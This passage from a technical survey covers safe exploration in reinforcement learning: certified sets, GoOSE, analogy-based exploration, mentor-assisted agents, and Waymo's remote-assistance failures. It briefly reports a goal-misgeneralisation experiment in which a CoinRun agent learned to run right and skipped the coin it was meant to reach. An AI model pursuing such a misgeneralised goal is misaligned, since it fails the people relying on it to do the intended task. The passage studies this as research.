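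On the real car, the safety constraint measured the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and its limit of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres. The results are good for a small car among tyres, but they don't show that the method could protect a machine that even light contact would break.

None of the safety theorems fully applies to these experiments. Vignola and colleagues state that their neural version is a heuristic and that the theorems do not cover it. The proof for SOOPER allows any model whose uncertainty is well calibrated, meaning that the true dynamics stay within the stated bounds everywhere, including far from the data. A Gaussian process with a standard kernel automatically becomes uncertain far from the data, but an ensemble may not, because networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction.

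Wendl and colleagues report that their ensembles gave reliable uncertainty estimates in practice, citing as evidence that the learner kept to its budget and performed well. In none of their three sets of experiments did they compare the networks' estimated uncertainty with their actual errors in states far from the data. Recalibration methods adjust a network to recorded outcomes, so they can't check its uncertainty where there are no records. The low number of violations is therefore evidence about these tasks and starting policies, but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar states.

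If unsafe behaviour was allowed while the initial data were being collected, a claim of no violations covers only what happened afterwards. The warm-up for ActSafe did not penalise unsafe behaviour, and Vignola and colleagues let a potentially unsafe policy collect the starting data for their simulated tasks.

### How much exploration the models saved

A rough calculation for the real car shows how much less data SBSRL needs than exhaustive exploration. The car has seven state variables and two controls, so dividing each into only ten values gives a billion state-action pairs. At 60 steps per second, trying each pair once would take more than six months of continuous driving, even if the car could start each trial in any state. SBSRL began with 25,000 recorded steps, or about seven minutes of driving at that rate, and then needed 75 episodes. It learned enough to drive one route well, but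 not which of the billion pairs are safe.

The published comparisons don't show how much of this saving comes from the model. All of SOOPER's baselines used the same model-based architecture, and SBSRL's baselines also learned models. CPO, one of ActSafe's baselines, is model-free, but it differs from ActSafe in many other ways. A fair test would give a model-based learner and a model-free learner the same starting data and safety rule, then count the steps each needed to reach the same reward.

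In these comparisons, better exploration did reduce the experience needed to find a good policy. In a cart-pole task with rare rewards, ActSafe found a good policy after a million steps of exploration. OPAX, which also learned a model but ignored safety, had not explored enough by then but succeeded with 1.25 million. The safety limit kept ActSafe in a smaller region, which happened to contain the rewarding states. On the pendulum, Vignola and colleagues found that SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes only exploring.

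Prior knowledge also accounted for part of the saving. Wendl and colleagues made a navigation task harder by halving the size of the goal. SOOPER started from a policy trained on the larger goal and learned the new task. When they kept that policy only as a fallback and trained the learner's own policy from scratch, the learner failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, although it had the same type of model.

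## Exploring only what the task requires

When SBSRL trained a real car, the car left nearly all of its billion state-action pairs untested, which did no harm because its one route never used them. A learner that can't try everything can therefore avoid most of what it hasn't tried, without having to infer whether it is safe.

Suppose the rover has to reach a cell nine metres east of its landing point. As before, every margin is 0.35 and L is 0.1 per metre. A reading at the landing point certifies the next three cells, a reading in the third cell certifies three more, and a reading in the sixth certifies the goal. The rover needs 3 readings, compared with 31 for the whole field. It extrapolates equally far from each reading in both cases, but the other 28 readings would only map ground that it never crosses.

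The rover still needs to extrapolate even if its route is short. Without extrapolation, it would enter eight cells outside its seed with no evidence that any of them is safe. If 5% of cells are unsafe and scattered at random, it has about a one-in-three chance of failing on the way. That is much better than a full survey, in which 20 rovers may fail, but still too risky to count as safe exploration.

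### Unneeded readings in methods that extrapolate

SafeOpt and SafeMDP use trials to enlarge the certified set, whether or not the task requires a larger one. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) gives an example with StageOpt, which finishes expanding the set before it looks for the best option. In the example, StageOpt keeps measuring points close to the safety threshold even though the function's maximum is already known to be safe.

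Wendl and colleagues make the same criticism of methods such as ActSafe, which learn a dynamics model and expand the set of safe policies before learning the task. They object that the learner has to train an extra policy unrelated to its task. SOOPER instead adds a bonus for uncertain states to the task reward, so it expands the set of safe policies while learning the task.

The learner must still expand the certified set to some extent, because the best policy may lie outside it at first. The data needed to certify that policy may come from places where the model predicts little reward, so a learner that looks for reward only among the policies it has already certified may never collect them.

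### The critical set

Massiani and colleagues worked out exactly which safety judgements a learner has to get right. They start from a nominal policy, the controller engineers would use if safety were no concern. A constraint lists the actions allowed in each state, and the machine takes the allowed action closest to the nominal policy's action. If the constraint allowed all viable actions and no others, the result would be the best safe policy.

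The critical set contains every state-action pair (s, a) for which

- failure is still avoidable in s,
- action a makes it unavoidable, and
- a is at least as close to the nominal action as the best safe action is.

They prove that a constraint including the best safe policy reproduces that policy in every viable state if and only if the constraint excludes the whole critical set.

Suppose a car enters a bend and can steer at any whole number of degrees from 0 to 9. Only angles from 5 to 8 keep it on the road. The nominal policy proposes 3. The best safe angle is 5, two degrees away, so the critical angles are 1, 2, 3 and 4. A constraint that allows only 0, 5 and 9 is wrong about five of the ten angles, but the car still steers at 5 and stays on the road.

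The proof follows the same reasoning. The constraint allows the best safe action, so the machine never picks an action further than that from the nominal one. Any fatal action that close is in the critical set, which the constraint excludes, so the machine never picks a fatal action. Conversely, if the constraint allows a critical action, the machine may pick it instead of the best safe one, because it is at least as close to the nominal action.

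Including the best safe action matters for safety as well as performance. If the learner wrongly removes 5 from the constraint in the example, the car steers at 0 and leaves the road, even though the constraint allows no critical angle.

Massiani and colleagues learn such a constraint by letting the machine follow its nominal policy within the current estimate and updating the estimate after every step, without a separate exploration strategy. If the estimate wrongly allows a critical action, the policy keeps choosing actions in that area until the learner excludes them. This concentrates the trials where they matter, but the learner may have to fail in order to discover its mistakes.

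They tested the idea on the simulated hovering craft that failed four times in 196 steps. The final estimate left out 43% of the viable state-action pairs. Even so, the learned policy's thrust differed from that of the best safe policy by only 2% of the thrust range on average and 10% at most. The learner had no dynamics model, but it extrapolated by using the Gaussian process of Heim and colleagues to estimate the constraint.

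In a second run, the nominal policy picked actions at random. It could propose any fatal action, so the critical set included every action that leads out of the viability kernel. After 197 steps, the estimate fell short of the viable set by 9%, so this run mapped more of the set than the first in almost the same number of steps. The two runs show that a controller can do well with a poor estimate of what is safe, but they don't show that leaving the rest of the set unmapped saved any trials, because a problem with one state variable and one control has little to leave out.

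### GoOSE

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause designed GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration) as an add-on for an ordinary optimiser that takes no account of safety. It keeps the usual certified set and also an optimistic set, which contains the options that further readings might still certify. It works as follows:

1. The optimiser proposes an option from the optimistic set.
2. If the option is in the certified set, the learner tries it.
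3. Otherwise, the learner ranks the uncertified options by how much they would help it reach the proposal. It finds the highest-ranked ones that a reading inside the certified set might certify, and takes the most uncertain of the readings that could do so.
4. The learner updates both sets and repeats step 3 until the proposal either enters the certified set or drops out of the optimistic set. If it drops out, the optimiser proposes something else.

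For a rover, the ranking might favour cells on the shortest path to the proposed destination. If every option has the same rank, GoOSE chooses its readings the same way SafeMDP does. GoOSE also repeats the distance test until no more options qualify, so one update can certify a chain of cells that SafeMDP would add one per round.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that every trial is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the ranking. As with SafeOpt, the proof requires a correct bound on the RKHS norm. Their limit on the number of readings is still high enough to explore everything the learner can safely reach, because the optimiser might query all of it. The evidence that GoOSE saves readings therefore comes from experiments.

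On 800 artificial maps, with sides of 20 to 90 cells, GoOSE needed 40% as many readings as SafeMDP to find a first safe path to a goal. On terrain data from 16 places on Mars, it needed 30% as many readings, and its exploration cost was 12.7% of SafeMDP's. On random functions, it also approached the best safe option faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt. This advantage was clearer in two dimensions than in one, because the edge of a two-dimensional safe set has more points that are irrelevant to the search.

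SafeMDP cannot take a goal into account, so it was bound to do worse than GoOSE at reaching one. SEO, an earlier method that can, is a fairer comparison. On the Martian maps, SEO needed 38.4% of SafeMDP's readings and had 0.7% of its exploration cost, but it took over 13 times as much computing time as GoOSE and cannot guarantee finding a path when one exists. Most of GoOSE's saving in readings over SafeMDP therefore came from having a goal.

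The Martian results also leave out the 1,000 noisy measurements, taken at random locations, that Turchetta and colleagues used to tune the Gaussian process for each map. They suggest that on a real mission these could come from satellite images. As in much practical work, they used a constant multiplier (β = 3) instead of the one with a proven guarantee.

### Practising on something similar

GoOSE learns about an uncertified state from states that the kernel treats as similar, usually nearby ones. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) lets a learner use evidence from much further away. In the paper's example, a tightrope walker has to cross between two tall buildings and first practises on a rope a few feet above the ground. A step on the low rope has the same effect on the walker's position as a step on the high one, so the walker can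 learn about the high rope without standing on it.

The designer describes such similarities with two functions. The analogy function α matches each possible next state s′ of one pair (s, a) with the corresponding next state of another pair (s̃, ã). For the walker, it matches "one step further along the low rope" with "one step further along the high rope". The other function, Δ, limits how much the probabilities can differ after this matching:

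Σ |T(s, a, s′) − T(s̃, ã, α(s′))| ≤ Δ,

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and the sum runs over all next states. If a step succeeds 90% of the time on the low rope and 88% on the high one, and the only other outcome is a stumble, then Δ must be at least 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04.

A good analogy can let the learner apply evidence from one situation to another that is too far away for a distance bound or an ordinary Gaussian process. But the learner relies on the designer to supply the analogy. If the high rope sways in the wind and the designer has set Δ to 0, practice on the low rope gives the walker false confidence.

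Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) computes the policy that would earn the most reward if the unknown dynamics were as favourable as the data allow. The learner follows this policy if every pair on its expected route is certified. Otherwise, the learner tries certified pairs that could provide evidence about the uncertified part of the route and about the way back from it. It then recalculates the route, which may change as the data rule out favourable possibilities.

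ASE handles random outcomes with unknown probabilities. It does know from the start which actions are immediately dangerous, and has to learn which harmless-looking actions lead to a state where only dangerous ones remain. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The learner starts with a safe seed in which it can travel between any two states.
- It can also travel between any two states in the full safe set, which contains every pair with a certain and safe way back to the seed.
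- These journeys don't take an extremely long time.
- Every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least τ, and the designer knows τ.
- Whenever the certified set could grow, each uncertified pair on the way back has a certified counterpart with Δ no larger than τ/4.

The learner needs τ to rule out outcomes it has never seen. If τ is 0.1, a possible outcome has less than a 5% chance of not appearing in 29 trials. The last assumption is for performance, since a learner that runs out of analogies stays safe but may follow a poor policy forever.

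With probability at least 1 − δ, ASE never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. Roderick and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of steps on which the learner does noticeably worse than the best safe policy. The bound is of little practical use because it allows for a number of trials per state-action pair that grows at least as fast as |S|H⁴, where |S| is the number of states and H reflects how far the learner has to travel and plan. With 400 states and H = 40, this is about a billion, before constant factors. They say that the bound doesn't capture the benefit of guided exploration, which they measure in simulations instead.

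One simulation was a grid of five islands, where the learner had to jump over dangerous cells to reach a goal. The other was a platform game in which a bad jump could make a later dangerous state unavoidable. The experiments compared ASE with three learners that had no safety rule: R-max, epsilon-greedy exploration, and MBIE, which explores only states that might be on a good route. All three could use the analogies. The table gives the average number of unsafe states each one encountered.

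| Method | Islands | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| ASE | 0 | 0 |

MBIE kept to the task and so encountered 98% fewer unsafe states than R-max on the islands and 85% fewer in the game, but only algorithms with a safety rule avoided them entirely. When Roderick and colleagues added ASE's safety rule to R-max and epsilon-greedy, neither reached an unsafe state. ASE took far fewer poor actions than these safe versions, and fewer than a version of itself that expanded the certified set in every direction. The comparison between the two versions of ASE is the paper's best evidence that following the task saves trials, because both extrapolate in the same way. But the designers chose analogies that suited both worlds, so the tests don't show what happens when an analogy is wrong.

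### Drifting off the route

A learner that certifies only a narrow route can end up outside it if its moves have random outcomes. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* adapts GoOSE to this problem by requiring that every possible outcome of a move be safe and leave a way back. The learner knows how likely each outcome is but has to learn which places are safe.

In the main test on a grid, the robot moved as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise moved diagonally to one side. Over 80 trials on eight maps, the new method always reached the goal and never entered an unsafe state. A version of GoOSE that checked its next intended cell and replanned when necessary reached the goal in 35% of trials.

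The results were weaker when positions were continuous. Tracking exact safe sets is then too difficult, so the method no longer requires a safe way back. It reached the goal in 70% of 425 runs and entered an unsafe state in 7%, while GoOSE reached the goal in 42% and entered an unsafe state in 50%. Another version lowers β by 1% whenever the robot runs out of places to investigate, down to a minimum of 1.45. It reached the goal in 88% of runs but entered an unsafe state in 10%. At β = 1.45, a point on the edge of the certified set has a 7% chance of being unsafe even if the Gaussian process is correct.

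The same approach let a simulated robot arm push past containers of unknown weight, where tipping one by more than 18 degrees counted as unsafe. The arm had to learn only about the containers in its way. In 55 trials, it got through 76% of the time with no violations when it assumed fairly high randomness, and 82% of the time with violations in 4% of trials when it assumed less. In two demonstrations, a real arm pushed past weighted crisp cans without tipping any too far.

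### When the task changes

Suppose the rover has reached its goal and now has to visit a cell nine metres north of the landing point. Its old readings still hold, so it can drive back along its route and needs only two more readings, three and six metres north of the landing point, for a total of five across both tasks. If later tasks keep leading to new parts of the field, the total approaches the number of readings in a full survey, and the rover drives farther than a full survey would require. Until then, it may have no certified detour if something blocks its route.

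GoOSE and ASE need more trials for a new task, but their certified sets remain just as safe. A constraint that is accurate only around the critical set can become unsafe when the task changes. The car's constraint allowed the angles 0, 5 and 9, which was safe while the nominal policy proposed 3. If a new policy proposes 9, the same constraint lets the car steer off the road. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the critical set changes with the policy. Anyone who reuses such a constraint for a new task has to treat it as untested.

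A designer who expects the task to change can have the learner explore more widely in advance. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) calculated how many episodes this takes when safety is not a concern. Their learner explores without any reward, and must then be able to find a nearly optimal policy for any reward function without new data. In the worst case, the number of episodes grows with S²A, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For a single reward known in advance, it grows with SA. Preparing for every task therefore takes about S times as many episodes, or 400 times as many for the rover. By this rough measure, exploring for each task separately takes fewer episodes until there have been about 400 tasks.

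Knowing which tasks might come up helps in theory. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) shows that the extra factor of S disappears from the main term if the reward comes from a limited class fixed in advance. But the bound has another term, which prevents the full saving unless the permitted error is below about 1/(SH), where H is the length of an episode. For the rover with 40-step episodes, that threshold is 1/16,000 of the highest reward for a single step.

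*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) reports that the number of episodes needed to explore under a safety limit matches the best results without one, up to constant factors. The learner starts with a safe baseline policy and keeps the expected cost of every episode below the limit. After exploring, it can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward, even under a new safety limit.

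This works because the limit applies to an average. Suppose the learner may average at most 0.1 crashes per episode and the baseline policy never crashes. For each episode, the learner may then choose at random between a policy that is sure to crash, with probability 0.1, and the baseline, with probability 0.9. It can gather data almost anywhere this way, though it may need about ten times as many episodes. Under a strict ban on failure, the learner would have to extrapolate or leave risky regions unexplored.

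An agent can also prepare where failures do no harm. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) first trains a "guide" to explore safely in a controlled environment, without any reward. Once the real task is known and failures are no longer acceptable, the guide helps a "student" policy behave safely, and its influence fades as the student becomes reliable. In the paper's experiments, the student learned the task faster with the guide's help. The approach assumes that what the guide learned about safety still holds in the real environment.

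A change in the dynamics is more serious than a new goal because it can make the old data wrong as well as incomplete. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), simulated robots lost a limb or had one repaired between tasks while the safety constraints stayed the same. Every method tested, including those designed to retain what they had learned, had more safety violations at the start of a new task.

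## Asking for help in unfamiliar states

A robot that has just lost a limb has little data about what is now safe, but a person watching it may know. If the learner can ask such a person, called a mentor, it doesn't have to test every new state itself or judge it using data from distant states. It can act alone where it has data from nearby states and ask for help everywhere else. This approach mainly requires the mentor's time rather than trials and failures.

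Suppose the rover's operator has a detailed satellite map and can tell whether any given cell is safe. The rover could avoid extrapolation entirely by asking about each of the 391 cells outside its seed. If it instead treats each approval as valid for every cell within 3 metres, and the whole field is safe, it needs only 16 questions, one for the centre of each 5-by-5 block. Extrapolating over this short distance saves 375 questions.

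### The chance of avoiding catastrophe

Plaut and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each round of their model, the agent sees an input and either picks an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

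The agent never sees these payoffs, because surviving a risky action doesn't show how risky it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

Regret in this model is the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's. If the mentor would survive with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.90, the regret is about 0.095. The usual standard in learning theory is only that the average regret per round approaches 0. An agent that took a risk of 1/√T in each of T rounds would meet that standard, but with T = 10,000 it would take a 1% risk 10,000 times. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach 0 as T grows. They also require the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach 0, so that it becomes self-sufficient.

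### Why the agent may have to keep asking

Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep regret bounded on every problem if the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than T. This holds even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe. On some problems, the agent must therefore either keep asking at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The proof uses two actions and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. It divides the inputs into equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other is slightly risky, with the risk highest in the middle of the section and zero at its ends. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others.

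In an example with a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the risk changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so a wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. The questions cover at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest, the agent can only guess, so it is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. The risks from those rounds add up to 11.25, which makes the chance of survival about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

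The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With a million sections, the chance of survival would be at least 61% even after a million wrong actions, because no section would be wide enough for the risk to grow.

### When the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn

The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes did no lasting harm. One version of this assumption uses the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy matching every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of rules "treat every spot on an X-ray above a certain size" has VC dimension 1, since no such rule treats the smaller of two spots and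 ignores the larger. In the construction above, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit.

If the VC dimension is finite and the inputs aren't too concentrated in any small region, both the regret and the share of rounds with questions can fall to 0. If the class also meets a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension, this holds even when an adversary chooses the inputs freely. Even the simple rule about spot sizes fails this condition if size can take any value between 0 and 1.

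### The familiarity test

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues give a more general version of the algorithm. In each state s, the agent does the following:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm predicts the mentor's action, a. The agent trains this algorithm by asking at random now and then, even in familiar states.
2. Among the states where the agent asked because they were unfamiliar, and the mentor chose a, the agent finds the one nearest to s.
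3. If that state is more than ε away, or there is none, the agent asks. It does what the mentor would do and records the state and the answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes action a without help.

The test uses only states where the mentor chose the action the algorithm now proposes. If a car's algorithm proposes accelerating in almost the same situation as one where the mentor braked, that record doesn't count, and the car may have to ask the mentor for help.

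The test relies on an assumption called local generalisation. If m(s) is the mentor's action in state s and μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a, then

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · d(s, s′).

So using the mentor's advice for s′ in state s adds a risk of at most L times the distance between s and s′. An unaided action that differs from the mentor's therefore adds a risk of at most Lε, and the total regret is at most Lε times the expected number of such mistakes.

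This is extrapolation over a limited distance, and it concerns advice rather than the ground itself. Plaut and colleagues argue that some such assumption is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which they prove is not achievable even with a finite VC dimension and well-spread inputs.

They set the threshold to ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), where n is the number of dimensions of the state. This gives:

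| Dimensions | T = 1,000 | T = 1 million | T = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The threshold shrinks as T grows because a longer run leaves more time for mistakes, so each has to be less dangerous. It increases with n because covering the space at a fixed distance takes exponentially more questions as n grows. In ten dimensions with a million steps, the agent treats a state 0.28 away as familiar. If L is 1, a mistake there could carry a 28% risk of catastrophe.

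Unlike the distance bounds that certify states directly, this method doesn't require the agent to know L. But the formula gives the threshold as a number without units, so somebody has to choose them. A threshold of 0.10 means 10 centimetres if the rover measures its position in metres, and 1 millimetre if it measures in centimetres. The choice doesn't affect whether the regret eventually approaches 0, but on a run of fixed length it determines how far the agent extrapolates, so in practice choosing the units is much like guessing L.

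Unlike the earlier paper, this one also covers reward in worlds where one action affects all later states. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start, so an agent fails if it chooses Hell where the mentor would have chosen Heaven. The proof shows that if each of the agent's actions leads to almost the same next states as the mentor's would, the agent is unlikely to end up somewhere much worse. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first guarantee of its kind for irreversible worlds with infinitely many states.

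The guarantee takes effect very slowly. In n dimensions, the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps, ignoring other factors. This term reaches 1% only when T is 10¹² in two dimensions and 10⁴⁴ in ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear when n is large, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent data gathered in advance, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

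### Abstaining without a mentor

If there is no mentor, the agent may still be able to abstain, meaning do nothing. For cases where not every input is far from what the agent knows, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that chooses when to abstain. As before, abstaining earns 0, and committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

The agent sets a trusted region of radius ln T around the familiar input and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)) and keeps an average of the rewards from each cube. It commits in a cube until the average is too low for noise or variation within the cube to explain, after which it always abstains there.

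With a million rounds and two dimensions, the radius is 13.8 and the sides are 0.032 long. If L is 1, the worst loss from one commitment is about 14, which is small compared with the million the agent might earn. Liaw and Plaut describe such mistakes as bad but not catastrophic. Beyond the radius, the agent gives up at most 1 per round, or at most 10,000 in total if 1% of inputs fall there.

Inside the region, however, the agent commits in every new cube and stops only after enough bad results. The example has about 600,000 squares, so if the inputs were spread evenly, the agent would see most squares only once or twice and would hardly ever collect enough evidence to stop. The algorithm limits the size of each loss but allows many losses. To avoid every harmful commitment, the agent would have to use the distance test and commit only where L guarantees a positive reward.

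Liaw and Plaut also assume that the agent knows L, T and the noise level. They suggest that their method could be improved by using results from neighbouring cubes and by expanding the trusted region around cubes that turn out well.

### An agent that leaves exploration to its mentor

Cohen and colleagues proposed their agent, Mentee, after proving that learners that keep trying everything end up destroyed or incapacitated. To explore, Mentee hands control to a mentor for a while and learns from what happens. Otherwise, it takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

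Mentee decides when to hand over to the mentor by estimating how much it would learn from doing so, rather than by measuring distance. It assigns probabilities to every computable world and to a set of possible mentor policies. It calculates how much these probabilities would change, on average, if the mentor acted for one step, two steps and so on. The larger the expected change, the more likely Mentee is to hand over.

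Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over approaches 0. Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can't go on learning a substantial amount forever. They also prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, as long as it gives little weight to the distant future. It may do better, because it learns about the world from the mentor and then makes its own plans.

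Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of -30 on every step from then on. The mentor had the locations of the traps and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee got more reward on average than its mentor, and more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps.

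The experiment shows that a mentor can be useful without being good at the task, as long as it is safe. But the test was favourable, because the mentor had perfect knowledge of the traps and Mentee knew from the start what kinds of things a cell could contain.

Cohen and colleagues are also clear that Mentee's exploration is the only part of its behaviour that is safe. When it acts alone, a wrong generalisation could still lead to its destruction. It asks for help where it expects to learn something, and it expects to learn little in a state that it wrongly believes it understands. The familiarity test limits the risk of each unaided action if local generalisation holds, but Mentee has no such limit.

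### Whether distance tracks danger

Local generalisation can fail in a poorly chosen representation. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably call for the same treatment. But if the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the two spots carry very different risks despite being nearly the same size. They reply that a better representation would place the spots far apart, and that the agent only needs to measure distances in that representation, not construct it. But measuring those distances correctly is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they admit is a major open problem.

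The opposite error, a representation that leaves out whatever makes a state dangerous, is worse because a dangerous state and a safe one can then be at distance 0 from each other, and no threshold will separate them.

An experiment in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this happens in trained neural networks. The experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to run right. In the test the coin was elsewhere, and the agent often jumped over it. A second agent, trained on levels where the coin had been moved, acted as the mentor.

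Asking for help improved the results, but the timing was poor. Agents that asked when they were unsure of their next action did so mostly at the right-hand wall, after they had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues then applied an anomaly detector, a program that scores how unusual an input is, to the agent's internal representation of the screen. This worked only about as well as asking at random moments.

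To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained rules for asking directly on the altered levels, which a real designer couldn't do. A rule given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. A rule given only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. They concluded that the representation probably didn't include the coin, since the agent had never needed to notice it. An agent could overlook a hazard in the same way if the hazard had never affected its reward.

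A broader comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), tested 23 methods of deciding when to ask an expert for help across 19 simulated environments. The agent had never practised with the expert, and each request reduced its score. No method was consistently the best, and all fell well short of a rule trained with access to the expert and the test conditions.

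### When the mentor is wrong

Plaut and colleagues guarantee the agent's performance only relative to its mentor's, so an agent with a reckless mentor can meet the guarantees and still cause a catastrophe. They argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one, it may be better to avoid the application.

Even a competent human can give a wrong answer. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes how a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash.

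The car had stopped and asked, as this approach requires, but the person who answered made an error. In Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, such an error could also spread. The agent records every answer it gets in an unfamiliar state, so one wrong answer can make the same mistake look familiar in every state within ε of that one.

### When no answer comes in time

The theory assumes that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually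 suspended the service.

A low average rate of questions doesn't prevent this, because the same unfamiliar event can affect every machine at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask one question every 100 minutes, and the staff can answer 20 a minute. Then 10 questions arrive each minute, half of what the staff can handle. If a power cut makes each car ask every 10 minutes, 100 questions arrive each minute, and at first the queue grows by 80 a minute. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure".

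The connection to the mentor can also fail. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Even with a connection, answering the questions one by one may not be enough. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

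An agent therefore needs something safe to do while it waits. A rover can stand still for hours, but a car that stops in a junction may block an ambulance. If waiting is dangerous in some states, the agent has to recognise them in advance and ask before it enters them.

Waymo's remedy was to give its cars more information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". If the cars ask for help less often, the queue of requests will be shorter, but they will make more crossings without help.
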